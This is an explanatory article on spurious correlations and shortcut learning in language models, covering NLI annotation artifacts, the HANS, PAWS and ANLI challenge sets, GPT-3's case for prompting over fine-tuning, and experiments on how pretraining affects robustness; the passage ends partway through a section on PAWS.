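# Large-scale pretraining, fine-tuning and reliance on spurious correlations: the case of GPT-3 and its successors

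## What are spurious correlations, and how are they detected in language models?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the input and the correct answer that holds in the training data but does not hold for the task in general. In the usual example, an image-recognition program learns from photographs that mostly show cows in pastures and camels in deserts. It can tell the two animals apart by the colour of the ground, and will then mistake a cow on sand for a camel. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a model for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The model had learned to detect the metal token that technicians lay in the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put it in slightly different places, so its position predicted how common the disease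 was, though it showed nothing about the patient's lungs.

Researchers call a spurious correlation a dataset artifact when it comes from the way people collected or annotated the data. A shortcut is a decision rule in a trained model that relies on a spurious correlation instead of solving the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same distinction between a correlation, which is a property of the data, and a shortcut, which arises only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. A dataset can therefore contain many artifacts that a particular model never uses.

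Language models, the systems behind chatbots, pick up spurious correlations from text in much the same way. The question of whether very large, broadly trained models do so less goes back to GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion adjustable parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) expected that steering GPT-3 with written instructions would expose it to fewer such correlations than retraining it for each task.

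### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on millions or billions of numbers called weights. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well. GPT-3 learned to predict the next word in documents that came mostly from the web. BERT, a smaller and older Google model used in many of the experiments, learned to fill in blanked-out words. Researchers call this kind of pretraining task-agnostic because it isn't designed for a particular task.

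In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). For example, one item from SNLI, a large NLI dataset, has the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" and the hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The correct label is contradiction.

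During fine-tuning, the developer runs the pair through the model, compares the output with the label, and slightly adjusts the weights so that "contradiction" becomes more probable for this input. The developer repeats this with thousands to hundreds of thousands of other labelled pairs; MNLI, another NLI dataset, supplies 392,702. The model gets no explanation of what a contradiction is, and any rule that gets the training labels right will satisfy the procedure, including one that ignores the premise.

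Prompting puts the task into the input text without changing the model's weights. In the zero-shot form, the developer enters the premise, followed by "Question: A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. True, False, or Neither?", and checks to which of the three answers the model assigns the highest probability. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on NLI items in this format. In the few-shot form, the prompt starts with solved items, typically 10 to 100 because no more fit into the text GPT-3 can process at once, and ends with the unsolved item. Any resulting improvement in the answer is called in-context learning, and it lasts only while the solved items are in the prompt.

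These routes expose the model to different amounts of a task's dataset, and so to more or fewer of its flaws. They are also hard to compare. A prompted GPT-3 differs from a fine-tuned BERT in size, pretraining text and method, so a difference between their scores cannot be attributed to any one of these. An experiment can show whether pretraining, size or prompting helps only if it varies that factor and holds the other two constant.

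### How crowdworkers left clues in SNLI and MNLI

SNLI and MNLI are large because they were crowdsourced. Paid online workers read a premise (in SNLI, an image caption) and were asked to write three sentences: one definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, conjectured that workers relied on routines to finish quickly. The bamboo item shows several of them. The entailed hypothesis, "There are at least three people on a loading dock", leaves out the people's sex and makes their number less exact. The neutral one, "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", adds a purpose, and the contradiction adds a "not".

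Gururangan and colleagues measured such habits by computing the pointwise mutual information of each word and label, log [p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label))], which is high when the two occur together more often than they would by chance. Generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment, and modifiers such as "tall" and "sad" with neutral. "Nobody", "no", "sleeping" and "cat" were associated with contradiction, "sleeping" because it is incompatible with almost any activity in a caption and "cat" probably because so many captions described dogs. Length also helped predict the label, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral. Of the entailed hypotheses, 8.8% used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the rest. Some of these habits may come from the SNLI guidelines, which illustrated the task with two dogs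 running through a field and offered "There are animals outdoors" as the sample entailment.

To measure how much these clues reveal, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple text classifier, on the hypotheses alone. The label describes the relation between two sentences, so a classifier that sees only one of them should do no better than guessing. It reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives 34.3%. On MNLI's two test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most common label. Other datasets also contain such clues. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that, in a parallel study by Poliak and coworkers, hypothesis-only models did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets.

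The 67% shows that a model could score well on the dataset without the premise, but it does not show whether models that receive the premise ignore it. So Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into those that fastText got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). DIIN, a strong NLI model of the time, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The drop is consistent with reliance on the clues, but it would also appear if items without telltale wording were harder to judge. The hard items also contain artifacts. For example, deleting every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels.

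### What makes a correlation spurious?

The correlation between the word "cat" and the contradiction label is plainly an accident of the SNLI dataset. The word "not" is harder to classify, because negation often does turn a true statement into a false one. Researchers have not settled on a rule for distinguishing accidental correlations from meaningful ones.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed the most radical rule, that every correlation between a single word and a label in a language understanding task is spurious. For example, most film reviews that contain "amazing" are favourable, but the word can follow "not" or be sarcastic, so a competent reader judges by the whole text. In a dataset that tests understanding, then, the word alone should give no information about the label. Formally, p(y | xᵢ), the probability of label y given feature xᵢ, should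 be the same for every label, so 1/2 with two labels and 1/3 with three. The paper calls a task that meets this condition a competency problem.

They also modelled how real datasets come to violate it. Suppose a writer draws examples from an unbiased source but discards each negative example containing "amazing" with probability r and draws again. Among the remaining examples with the word, the positive share is 1/(2 − r). This is one half if the writer discards none of the negative examples and two thirds if the writer discards half of them. The share does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more data by the same process does not reduce the bias.

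More data makes the bias easier to detect, because the same small deviation gives a larger test statistic. Gardner and colleagues test each word with z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n), where p̂ is the label's share among the word's n occurrences and p₀ is the share expected without bias. Many words in SNLI fail the test, even "for" and "to", which occur slightly more often with the neutral label than expected. Such mild biases affect models. When the whole input was a single word, a model fine-tuned on SNLI gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the words with the highest z than for those with the lowest, although a single word is an odd input to judge a model by.

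Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objected that the rule treats very different correlations alike. If reviewers like pizza, then both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive label. Only "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense, because replacing it with "movie" usually leaves the label unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" flips it. "Pizza" is also more likely to mislead elsewhere, since it is easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism. In Eisenstein's toy grammar, some part of the sentence will predict the sentiment by itself unless topic and sentiment are unrelated and negation occurs in exactly half of the positive and half of the negative reviews. Real text will rarely be so balanced. Eisenstein concludes that a useful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the task.

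*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses two probabilities to distinguish features like "not" from irrelevant ones. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, and a good model should ignore it. A "not" in a contradiction scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a model has to use it but goes wrong if it uses nothing else. The same is true of word overlap between premise and hypothesis.

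Even if every single-word correlation is spurious, balancing a dataset until no word predicts a label does not solve the problem. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, showed this with four tiny reviews: "very good" (positive), "very bad" (negative), "not good" (negative) and "not bad" (positive). Each word occurs once with each label, yet a model can memorise the word pairs and then misjudge "not very good" because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs would move the problem to longer phrases, and balancing every combination would leave a model nothing to learn. Some of these correlations are also knowledge, such as the fact that people are usually happy to receive a gift, which a reader should assume without further context.

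Researchers have still not agreed on what makes a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 12 (4%) define spuriousness causally, as statisticians do. Far more (44%) define it as a failure to generalise to new data. Other criteria are irrelevance to the task (36%), social harm (28%) and reliance on cues that a human would not use (18%), and a paper could be counted under more than one. Defining a spurious correlation by its failure in the task at large belongs with the 44%. Bell and Wang point out that researchers who use such definitions rarely specify which new data they mean. In experiments on language models, whoever builds the test set usually makes that choice.

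### Three challenge sets: HANS, PAWS and ANLI

A challenge set is a collection of test items on which a known shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, which targets the rule "answer entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise". "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", although the words are the same. HANS also covers narrower versions of the rule, as when the hypothesis copies a clause: "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" does not entail "The actor slept". The MNLI training data favors the rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support it and only 261 in which it gives the wrong label. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could label them correctly by learning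 a second shortcut while keeping the first.

HANS consists of 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates, and in half of them the hypothesis follows from the premise. There are two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model that always applies the shortcut also scores 50%, because it gets every entailed pair right and every other pair wrong. The two halves therefore need separate scores. The four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI came close to this pattern in 2019, with near-perfect accuracy on the entailed half and mostly less than 10% on the other.

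*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) applies the same idea to paraphrase detection, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. A common training set for this task, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), holds about 400,000 pairs of questions from Quora. Only about 1,000 of these pairs contain the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases, so a model has little chance to learn that word order matters. To add more such pairs, Zhang, Baldridge and He used a program that swapped words within a sentence and kept the results that a language model rated as natural, producing pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". Because most swaps change the meaning, they also created paraphrases with high word overlap by machine-translating Wikipedia sentences into German and back. Five people judged each pair.

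Only 31.3% of the pairs in the Quora part of PAWS are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "paraphrase" scores about 31%, while one that always answers "not a paraphrase" scores about 69% without understanding the sentences any better.

ANLI (Adversarial NLI) tests for model errors without targeting a single shortcut. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave human writers a passage, a target label and access to a model, and asked them to write a hypothesis that the model would mislabel. Other people checked each apparent error, and the test sets include only the errors they confirmed. Data collection ran for three rounds, each with a stronger model. In one item, the passage defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons, and the hypothesis reads "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model labeled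 this as entailment, but the correct label is contradiction. The three labels are equally common, so random guessing gives 33% accuracy.

ANLI is free of the older datasets' artifacts but has some of its own. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI scores between 29% and 33% on ANLI, no better than chance. When trained on ANLI's own hypotheses, it scores 51.0% in the first round and about 42% in the other two. The items also reflect the models that the writers were trying to fool. RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, outperforms BERT on SNLI and MNLI. With the same training data, however, it does worse than BERT in the second and third rounds, where the writers targeted RoBERTa models. An ANLI score therefore depends partly on how much a model resembles the targeted models.

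Challenge sets are one of several ways to detect spurious correlations. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant to the label and check that the prediction stays the same, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that flips the true label and check that the prediction flips too. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) also surveys feature attribution, which scores each word of an input by its contribution to the prediction. In BERT-type NLI models, this method has given high scores to function words and negations in the hypothesis.

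### The robustness gap and how to misread it

Most experiments on shortcuts report two figures. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test items from the same source as the training data, such as MNLI's own test items for a model fine-tuned on MNLI. Challenge accuracy is accuracy on a challenge set such as HANS. The robustness gap is in-distribution accuracy minus challenge accuracy. A model that relies on a shortcut should have a large gap, because the shortcut works on in-distribution items but fails on challenge items.

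A small gap is less informative, as three invented models show.

| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Challenge accuracy | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| B | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| C | 90% | 75% | 15 points |

B and C both halve A's gap, but only C gets more challenge items right than A. B gets fewer right, and its gap is smaller only because its accuracy fell even more on the ordinary items. A model that picks among three labels at random does best by this measure. It scores 33% on MNLI and 50% on HANS, where neutral and contradiction count as one label, so its gap is minus 17 points.

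This mistake is easy to make when comparing prompting with fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that few-shot prompting generally did much worse on ordinary benchmarks than the best fine-tuned models. The term "in-distribution" also fits prompted models only loosely. A zero-shot model has had no training set for the task, so the term just means the dataset's ordinary test items.

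Low accuracy on a challenge set is also ambiguous because a model may fail an item either by following the shortcut or by lacking a skill that the item demands. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned a large RoBERTa on MNLI and tested it on two groups of non-entailed pairs with high word overlap. It classified 56.2% of the pairs from HANS correctly and 93.6% of those from MNLI's own development set, although the overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer in both groups. HANS also requires understanding passives and adverbs such as "probably" in constructions that are rare in MNLI, so unfamiliar grammar may cause some of the errors. Missing skills are an even stronger explanation for failures on ANLI. Nie and colleagues had an expert label 500 development items per round by the kind of inference involved. On average, 58% called for outside knowledge or additional facts and 27% for reasoning about numbers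 or quantities.

McCoy and colleagues had anticipated the objection for HANS. Where an item depends on how a verb combines with other phrases, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions. They also tested people on the items. Linguists got 97% right and crowdworkers 76%, compared with the 92% another study had found for crowdworkers on MNLI, so the sentences are hard. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on the two halves of the set (75% and 77% correct), whereas the models' errors were almost all on the half where overlap misleads. BERT also does well on tests of grammatical agreement that require telling subject from object, yet it got 0% on pairs that swap the two. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to its training data, it did very well on HANS, which suggests that it could represent the distinction but that MNLI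 had too few examples that required it. Errors that all follow the shortcut are better evidence of reliance on it than a low score is, but ANLI cannot provide that evidence because it has no matching half where a shortcut would succeed.

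## Why did GPT-3's authors expect general pretraining to help?

In 2020, developers usually adapted a pretrained language model to a task by fine-tuning it on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues began the GPT-3 paper with three reasons to look for an alternative. Collecting a large dataset for every new task is expensive. People usually need only a short instruction or a couple of examples to do a new task. And a fine-tuned model can score well on a benchmark by exploiting spurious correlations in the training data, so its score may overstate how well it performs the underlying task.

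### The argument against narrow training data

Brown and colleagues worry about spurious correlations because, they say, the potential to exploit them grows with the expressiveness of the model, meaning the range of rules it can represent, and with the narrowness of its training data. They don't derive this claim, but there are simple reasons to believe it. A classifier that only adds up scores for single words can learn that hypotheses containing "cat" are often labelled contradictions. A larger network can learn this too, along with shortcuts the classifier can't represent, such as those based on word pairs or on the overlap between premise and hypothesis. Narrow data matters because it contains few examples that would expose a shortcut. In texts more varied than SNLI's image captions, for example, "sleeping" would also occur in many true hypotheses.

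A classifier that weighs single words can never solve NLI properly, because the answer depends on how two sentences relate. A more expressive model can represent more shortcuts, but it can also represent the intended rule, a benefit the claim leaves out. The claim therefore describes what a model could exploit, but not which rule it will end up using.

Developers make models large and expressive so that they can absorb a great deal during pretraining, then fine-tune them on a single narrow dataset. As evidence that this causes problems, Brown and colleagues cite the HANS results, the annotation artifacts in SNLI, and a finding by Hendrycks and coworkers that larger models do not necessarily generalise better to new kinds of data. This evidence supports the criticism of fine-tuning, but it can't show that prompting does better, because it comes from models trained on a task's own dataset.

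The argument for prompting is that it doesn't change the model's weights and shows the model very little of the dataset. Suppose that 1% of MNLI's hypotheses contain a certain word, and that 60% of those hypotheses are contradictions, rather than the third expected by chance. The word then occurs about 3,900 times in the training set, and the share of contradictions is about 35 standard errors above chance, so a fine-tuned model has ample opportunity to learn the correlation. A prompt with 50 examples has a 60% chance of not containing the word at all, and a zero-shot prompt contains no examples from the dataset.

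Brown and colleagues word the conclusion cautiously. They credit few-shot prompting with a "reduced potential to learn an overly narrow distribution". They mention avoiding spurious correlations only for zero-shot prompting, which they also call the most challenging method.

They also left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples in a few-shot prompt or merely recognises one it learned during pretraining. If it only recognises the task, the examples can hardly teach it an artifact. If it learns the task from them, it can also learn their flaws, though from a much smaller sample.

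### Correlations in the pretraining text, and the missing experiment

Brown and colleagues wrote that zero-shot prompting avoids spurious correlations "unless they occur very broadly across the large corpus of pre-training ...". The link between "cat" and contradiction comes from SNLI and is unlikely to be common across the web, but stereotypes are common there. When the team tested GPT-3 for gender bias, the model was more likely to continue a text about an occupation with a male word than with a female one, and they concluded that "internet-trained models have internet-scale biases".

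This exception applies to fine-tuned models too, because they start from the same kind of pretraining. Prompting still removes one source of spurious correlations, the task dataset. But a developer who knows about a bias in the pretraining text can fine-tune the model on examples that contradict it, whereas a prompt has room for only a few.

Web text can also include the task datasets. Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark items from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They found 132 items from the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, in the training text. For most benchmarks, scores barely changed when they excluded the suspect items. Even so, a model that is only prompted with a task may already have seen some of its dataset during pretraining.

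Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3, which is the main gap in their paper. They said they were focusing on task-agnostic performance and called fine-tuning a promising direction for future work. They compared the prompted GPT-3 with fine-tuned models that were much smaller and often had a different design. Of HANS, PAWS and ANLI, they used only ANLI, on which GPT-3 did little better than chance. A direct test would fine-tune one copy of GPT-3, prompt another, and test both copies on ordinary and challenge items.

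Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues observed in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that in-context learning had become popular partly because fine-tuned models pick up spurious correlations. Earlier comparisons of the two methods had not settled the question, because they used models of different sizes.

### Did they expect size to protect a fine-tuned model?

Ryu and Nakajima's *Analysis and Mitigation of Dataset Artifacts in OpenAI GPT-3* credits the GPT-3 paper with a claim that contradicts that paper's introduction. It cites Brown and colleagues for the view that, "even with traditional fine-tuning", GPT-3's greater expressiveness should make it more robust and less susceptible to dataset artifacts. The introduction says that greater expressiveness increases the risk of relying on such artifacts, and that this causes problems when a model is fine-tuned on a narrow dataset.

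The paper's main finding is that larger models do better when prompted and tend to gain more from additional examples in the prompt. This finding concerns accuracy on mostly ordinary benchmarks, and it does not show which rules a model of the same size would learn from a narrow training set. Concluding from it that size makes models more robust in general is an understandable mistake. Ryu and Nakajima themselves concluded from their experiments that GPT-3 is vulnerable to common dataset artifacts despite its size.

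A large pretrained model could still be more robust than a small one after fine-tuning. That would require a different explanation, in which pretraining changes what the model learns from the same examples.

### An illustration: how many counterexamples does a learner need?

To see how this could work, suppose a learner is considering two rules for deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis. The intended rule compares their meanings, and the shortcut is the word-overlap rule that HANS targets. In the training data, the rules disagree only on the counterexamples, where the shortcut is wrong. Each example has one of two labels, and the learner assumes that 10% of examples are mislabeled at random.

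By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies its odds for the intended rule by a likelihood ratio after each example. The ratio is the probability of the observed label if the intended rule is correct, divided by its probability if the shortcut is correct. Where the rules agree, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. On a correctly labelled counterexample, the intended rule gives the observed label a probability of 0.9 and the shortcut gives it 0.1, so the odds increase by a factor of 9. After k such counterexamples,

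odds after training = prior odds × 9ᵏ.

The table follows two learners, whose prior odds for the intended rule are 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 10.

| Counterexamples | Odds for the intended rule, starting at 1 to 1,000 | Odds for the intended rule, starting at 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 10 |
| 1 | 9 to 1,000 | 9 to 10 |
| 2 | 81 to 1,000 | 81 to 10 |
| 3 | 729 to 1,000 | 729 to 10 |
| 4 | 6,561 to 1,000 | 6,561 to 10 |

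The learner that starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 needs four counterexamples before the intended rule becomes more likely than the shortcut, while the one that starts at 1 to 10 needs two. A counterexample that annotators mislabel divides the odds by 9 instead of multiplying them by 9, so it cancels out a correct one.

In a neural network, the prior odds stand for whatever makes one rule easier to learn than another before training on the task begins. For a network with random weights, word overlap is probably much easier to learn than entailment. Pretraining may narrow that gap in difficulty, because predicting text well requires some grasp of who did what to whom. A pretrained model could then learn the intended rule from fewer counterexamples.

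Without counterexamples, a model's prior determines whether it follows the shortcut or the intended rule. Even a hundred thousand examples on which the two rules agree don't change their relative odds, so pretraining can help only by changing the prior. Prompted models are usually in this position. A zero-shot prompt contains no examples, and a prompt with 50 examples chosen at random from MNLI has about a 3% chance of including a counterexample, since only 261 of the 392,702 pairs are counterexamples. If a model avoids the shortcut without a counterexample in its prompt, it is almost certainly because pretraining already favoured the intended rule.

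In the example so far, ordinary training examples favour neither rule, so there is no reason to worry about a narrow dataset. That changes if the learner applies the intended rule less reliably than the shortcut. Suppose its attempts at the intended rule match 85% of the ordinary labels and the shortcut matches 90%. If the learner takes both error rates into account, each ordinary example multiplies the odds for the shortcut by about 1.1 on average. A hundred of them multiply the odds by about 17,000, which outweighs four counterexamples. A large dataset with few counterexamples could therefore undo the advantage that pretraining gave the intended rule.

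### Networks can memorise the exceptions

The learner in the example has to use one rule for everything. A neural network with enough weights can instead follow the shortcut in general and memorise the training examples on which the shortcut fails. The network then labels every counterexample in the training set correctly but still gets new ones wrong.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found this pattern in image classifiers. In one experiment, they trained networks to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Hair colour was correlated with gender, and blond men were the rarest group. They gave rare examples extra weight in training to offset their rarity, and varied only the width of the network. The narrowest network mislabelled 25.6% of the test images in the group where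 it did worst. Wide networks that made no training errors mislabelled more than 60% in their worst group, although their average accuracy was higher.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large networks tend towards solutions that require memorising few examples. If a spurious feature predicts the label for 90% of the training data, a network that uses it has to memorise only the other 10%. Using a relevant but noisier feature might leave more examples to memorise. They tested this on artificial data, varying the size of the majority for which the spurious correlation held and how informative the spurious feature was compared with the relevant one. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on the rare groups only when both were high enough. When the majority and minority groups were the same size, larger models did better.

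These results support the premise that combining an expressive model with narrow data is risky. They also suggest how pretraining might help, since a model that already clearly represents the relevant feature has less to gain from the spurious one. But pretraining didn't prevent the problem in another experiment, in which Sagawa and colleagues used features from a pretrained image network to train classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The larger classifiers again did worse on birds against an unusual background. The effect of size also depended on the extra weight given to rare examples, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use. Without it, models of every size did badly on the rare groups.

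*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) later traced part of the memorisation to a small share of neurons that strongly affected accuracy on the exceptions during training but had little influence on the majority of examples. This could explain why accuracy on exceptions is high in training and poor in testing. A fine-tuned model's success on the exceptions in its training set is therefore weak evidence that it no longer relies on the shortcut.

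### Should large-scale fine-tuning end?

Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) made the same argument in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, which describes a Microsoft and NVIDIA model three times the size of GPT-3. They blamed poor generalisation on the combination of enormous learning capacity and narrow task datasets, and thought the supposed advantages of few-shot prompting needed testing. After an experiment with HANS, they concluded that in-context learning does not automatically solve the problem, because accuracy was highest when the examples in the prompt resembled the test items.

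The failure of dataset balancing led Schwartz and Stanovsky to ask whether researchers should stop fine-tuning on large datasets and use zero-shot or few-shot methods instead, so that models never encounter many of the correlations that annotators introduce. They describe an arms race in which researchers filter out the examples that are easy for current models, and larger models then solve the rest. On HellaSwag, a set of questions about how a situation continues, the first models tested scored 47% and later ones reached 93%. On WinoGrande, a set of pronoun problems, accuracy rose from 79% to 90%. Filtering with a stronger model removes subtler correlations, but the next model may pick up ones that are subtler still.

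Schwartz and Stanovsky cautioned that a model can pick up spurious correlations from a small number of examples, though they considered this less of a problem when its weights stay fixed. They added that it can also pick them up during pretraining, an exception that Brown and colleagues had already made. They also doubted that language modelling teaches a model everything it needs for tasks such as summarisation and dialogue. As a rule of thumb, they suggested considering few-shot methods for datasets on which the best models approach or surpass human performance. They still wanted researchers to build datasets, but with most of the examples in the test set.

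The rule of thumb can fail because a model can approach human scores on a dataset by exploiting its artifacts, so a high score doesn't always show that pretrained models have the skill. In that case, switching to few-shot prompting would remove the advantage gained from the artifacts and reveal much lower competence. The evaluation would be more accurate, but the developer wouldn't have a better model.

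Prompting also doesn't resolve Schwartz and Stanovsky's complaint that most tasks force a model to choose from a fixed set of labels, which they think encourages guessing from superficial cues. They gave a large RoBERTa model, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The sentence doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant, but the model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence. Three methods for interpreting the prediction all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend letting models abstain or ask for more information. The "neither" option in GPT-3's NLI prompts did not allow this, since it stood for the neutral label.

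OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning platform, for reasons that may have nothing to do with robustness. It stopped accepting new customers on May 7, 2026. Existing customers can start new training jobs through January 6, 2027, according to an email that a customer quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Models that they have already fine-tuned will remain available until OpenAI retires the underlying base models.

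### Nostalgebraist's doubts about few-shot prompting

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger with experience in applied machine learning, was an early sceptic. The post *gpt 3 a disappointing paper*, written in late May 2020, described GPT-3 as a larger GPT-2 with unimpressive few-shot results. In the discussion below it, Nostalgebraist argued that spending a few days preparing a dataset for the exact problem usually gave better results than anything achievable without one. In Nostalgebraist's view, few-shot prompting required searching for a good prompt instead, and generally gave worse results while using much more computing power. Nostalgebraist also expected fine-tuning a model of GPT-3's size to widen the gap.

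This objection is about usefulness, but it is also relevant to spurious correlations. The GPT-3 argument depends on the training data being narrower than the task. Developers can match the two more closely by collecting examples from the application itself, and a correlation that also holds in the application does no harm until conditions change. The objection is weaker for datasets such as SNLI, where crowdworkers invented the hypotheses, because no application would produce sentences with the same patterns.

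Other readers replied that Nostalgebraist had confused the practical value of the result with what it implied about larger models. Some abilities, such as arithmetic, had appeared only at the largest sizes, so a flat trend on other tasks might not last. One reader pointed to a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, on which GPT-3 had done little better than chance. Someone had since closed half the gap between GPT-3 and fine-tuned models by rewriting only the prompt. The paper's low scores were therefore partly due to its prompts, and Nostalgebraist agreed that the GPT-3 team had put almost no effort into them.

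Nostalgebraist also questioned whether the model learned much from the examples in a prompt. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, one example helped, but more made little further difference. For arithmetic, the GPT-3 team put 50 solved problems in the prompt. A model that already knows addition shouldn't need 50 examples to recognise it, and Nostalgebraist thought a language model was unlikely to work out the rules from the prompt if it didn't already know them. If the examples mostly identify the task, they are unlikely to correct a shortcut learned in pretraining or to teach a new one.

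## Does pretraining help a model that is then fine-tuned?

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) measured what pretraining contributes by training two copies of BERT-base (110 million weights) on the same task data, one pretrained and one starting from random weights. They also fine-tuned BERT-large (340 million weights) and two RoBERTa models, which share BERT's architecture but were pretrained on about ten times as much text. They trained one set of models on MNLI and tested it on HANS, and trained another on the question pairs of QQP and tested it on the Quora part of PAWS. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

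| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Without pretraining, BERT-base scores about 50% on HANS, as would a model that always follows the overlap shortcut. Pretraining raises its score by 12.6 points. RoBERTa-base, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on more text, scores another 11.6 points higher, and the large models do better than the base ones. The robustness gap, the difference between MNLI and HANS accuracy, would not show that pretraining helps BERT-base. It grows from 18 to 22 points with pretraining because accuracy rises even more on MNLI than on HANS.

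On PAWS, BERT-base does slightly worse with pretraining than without it, and no model scores above 43%. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would score higher than all of them. An explanation of the gains on HANS therefore also has to account for their absence on PAWS.

### Learning from a few counterexamples

Tu and colleagues suspected that pretrained models were learning from the few MNLI examples on which the overlap shortcut fails. They found 727 non-entailed pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, about 0.2% of the training set. (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, presumably because they matched words differently.)

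To test this idea, they ranked MNLI's non-entailed pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. They then fine-tuned the models after removing increasing numbers of the highest-ranked pairs, and accuracy on HANS fell as more were removed. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models scored close to chance, no better than models without pretraining, although RoBERTa-large did slightly better. Removing the same number of randomly chosen examples did not cause a comparable drop.

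The experiment shows that the gain depends on the task data, but it doesn't show that 727 examples produce all of the gain. The removed 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, so it also included many pairs with high but incomplete overlap, and the models may have learned from those too.

The scores on different kinds of HANS items also support the explanation, because BERT-base and RoBERTa-base both did best on the kind for which MNLI has the most counterexamples. Of the 727 counterexamples, 85% rearrange words from the premise, like the pair about the doctors and the lawyer. BERT-base scored 75.8% on HANS items of this kind, but only 52.7% on items whose hypothesis copies a continuous stretch of the premise, such as "The manager saw the tourists" from "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists". RoBERTa-base scored 88.5% and 63.9%, respectively.

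Of the two rules the model could learn, pretraining seems to have made the intended one more likely than before, but not more likely than the shortcut. A few hundred counterexamples could then be enough for the model to learn the intended rule, but without them it still relied on the shortcut.

### Why the same models failed on PAWS

QQP also contains 247 counterexamples, pairs of questions that use the same words but differ in meaning. To see how many examples a model needs to learn such patterns, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on 11,990 examples from PAWS and the same number from HANS. Every model quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly and reached only about 90% with the full set.

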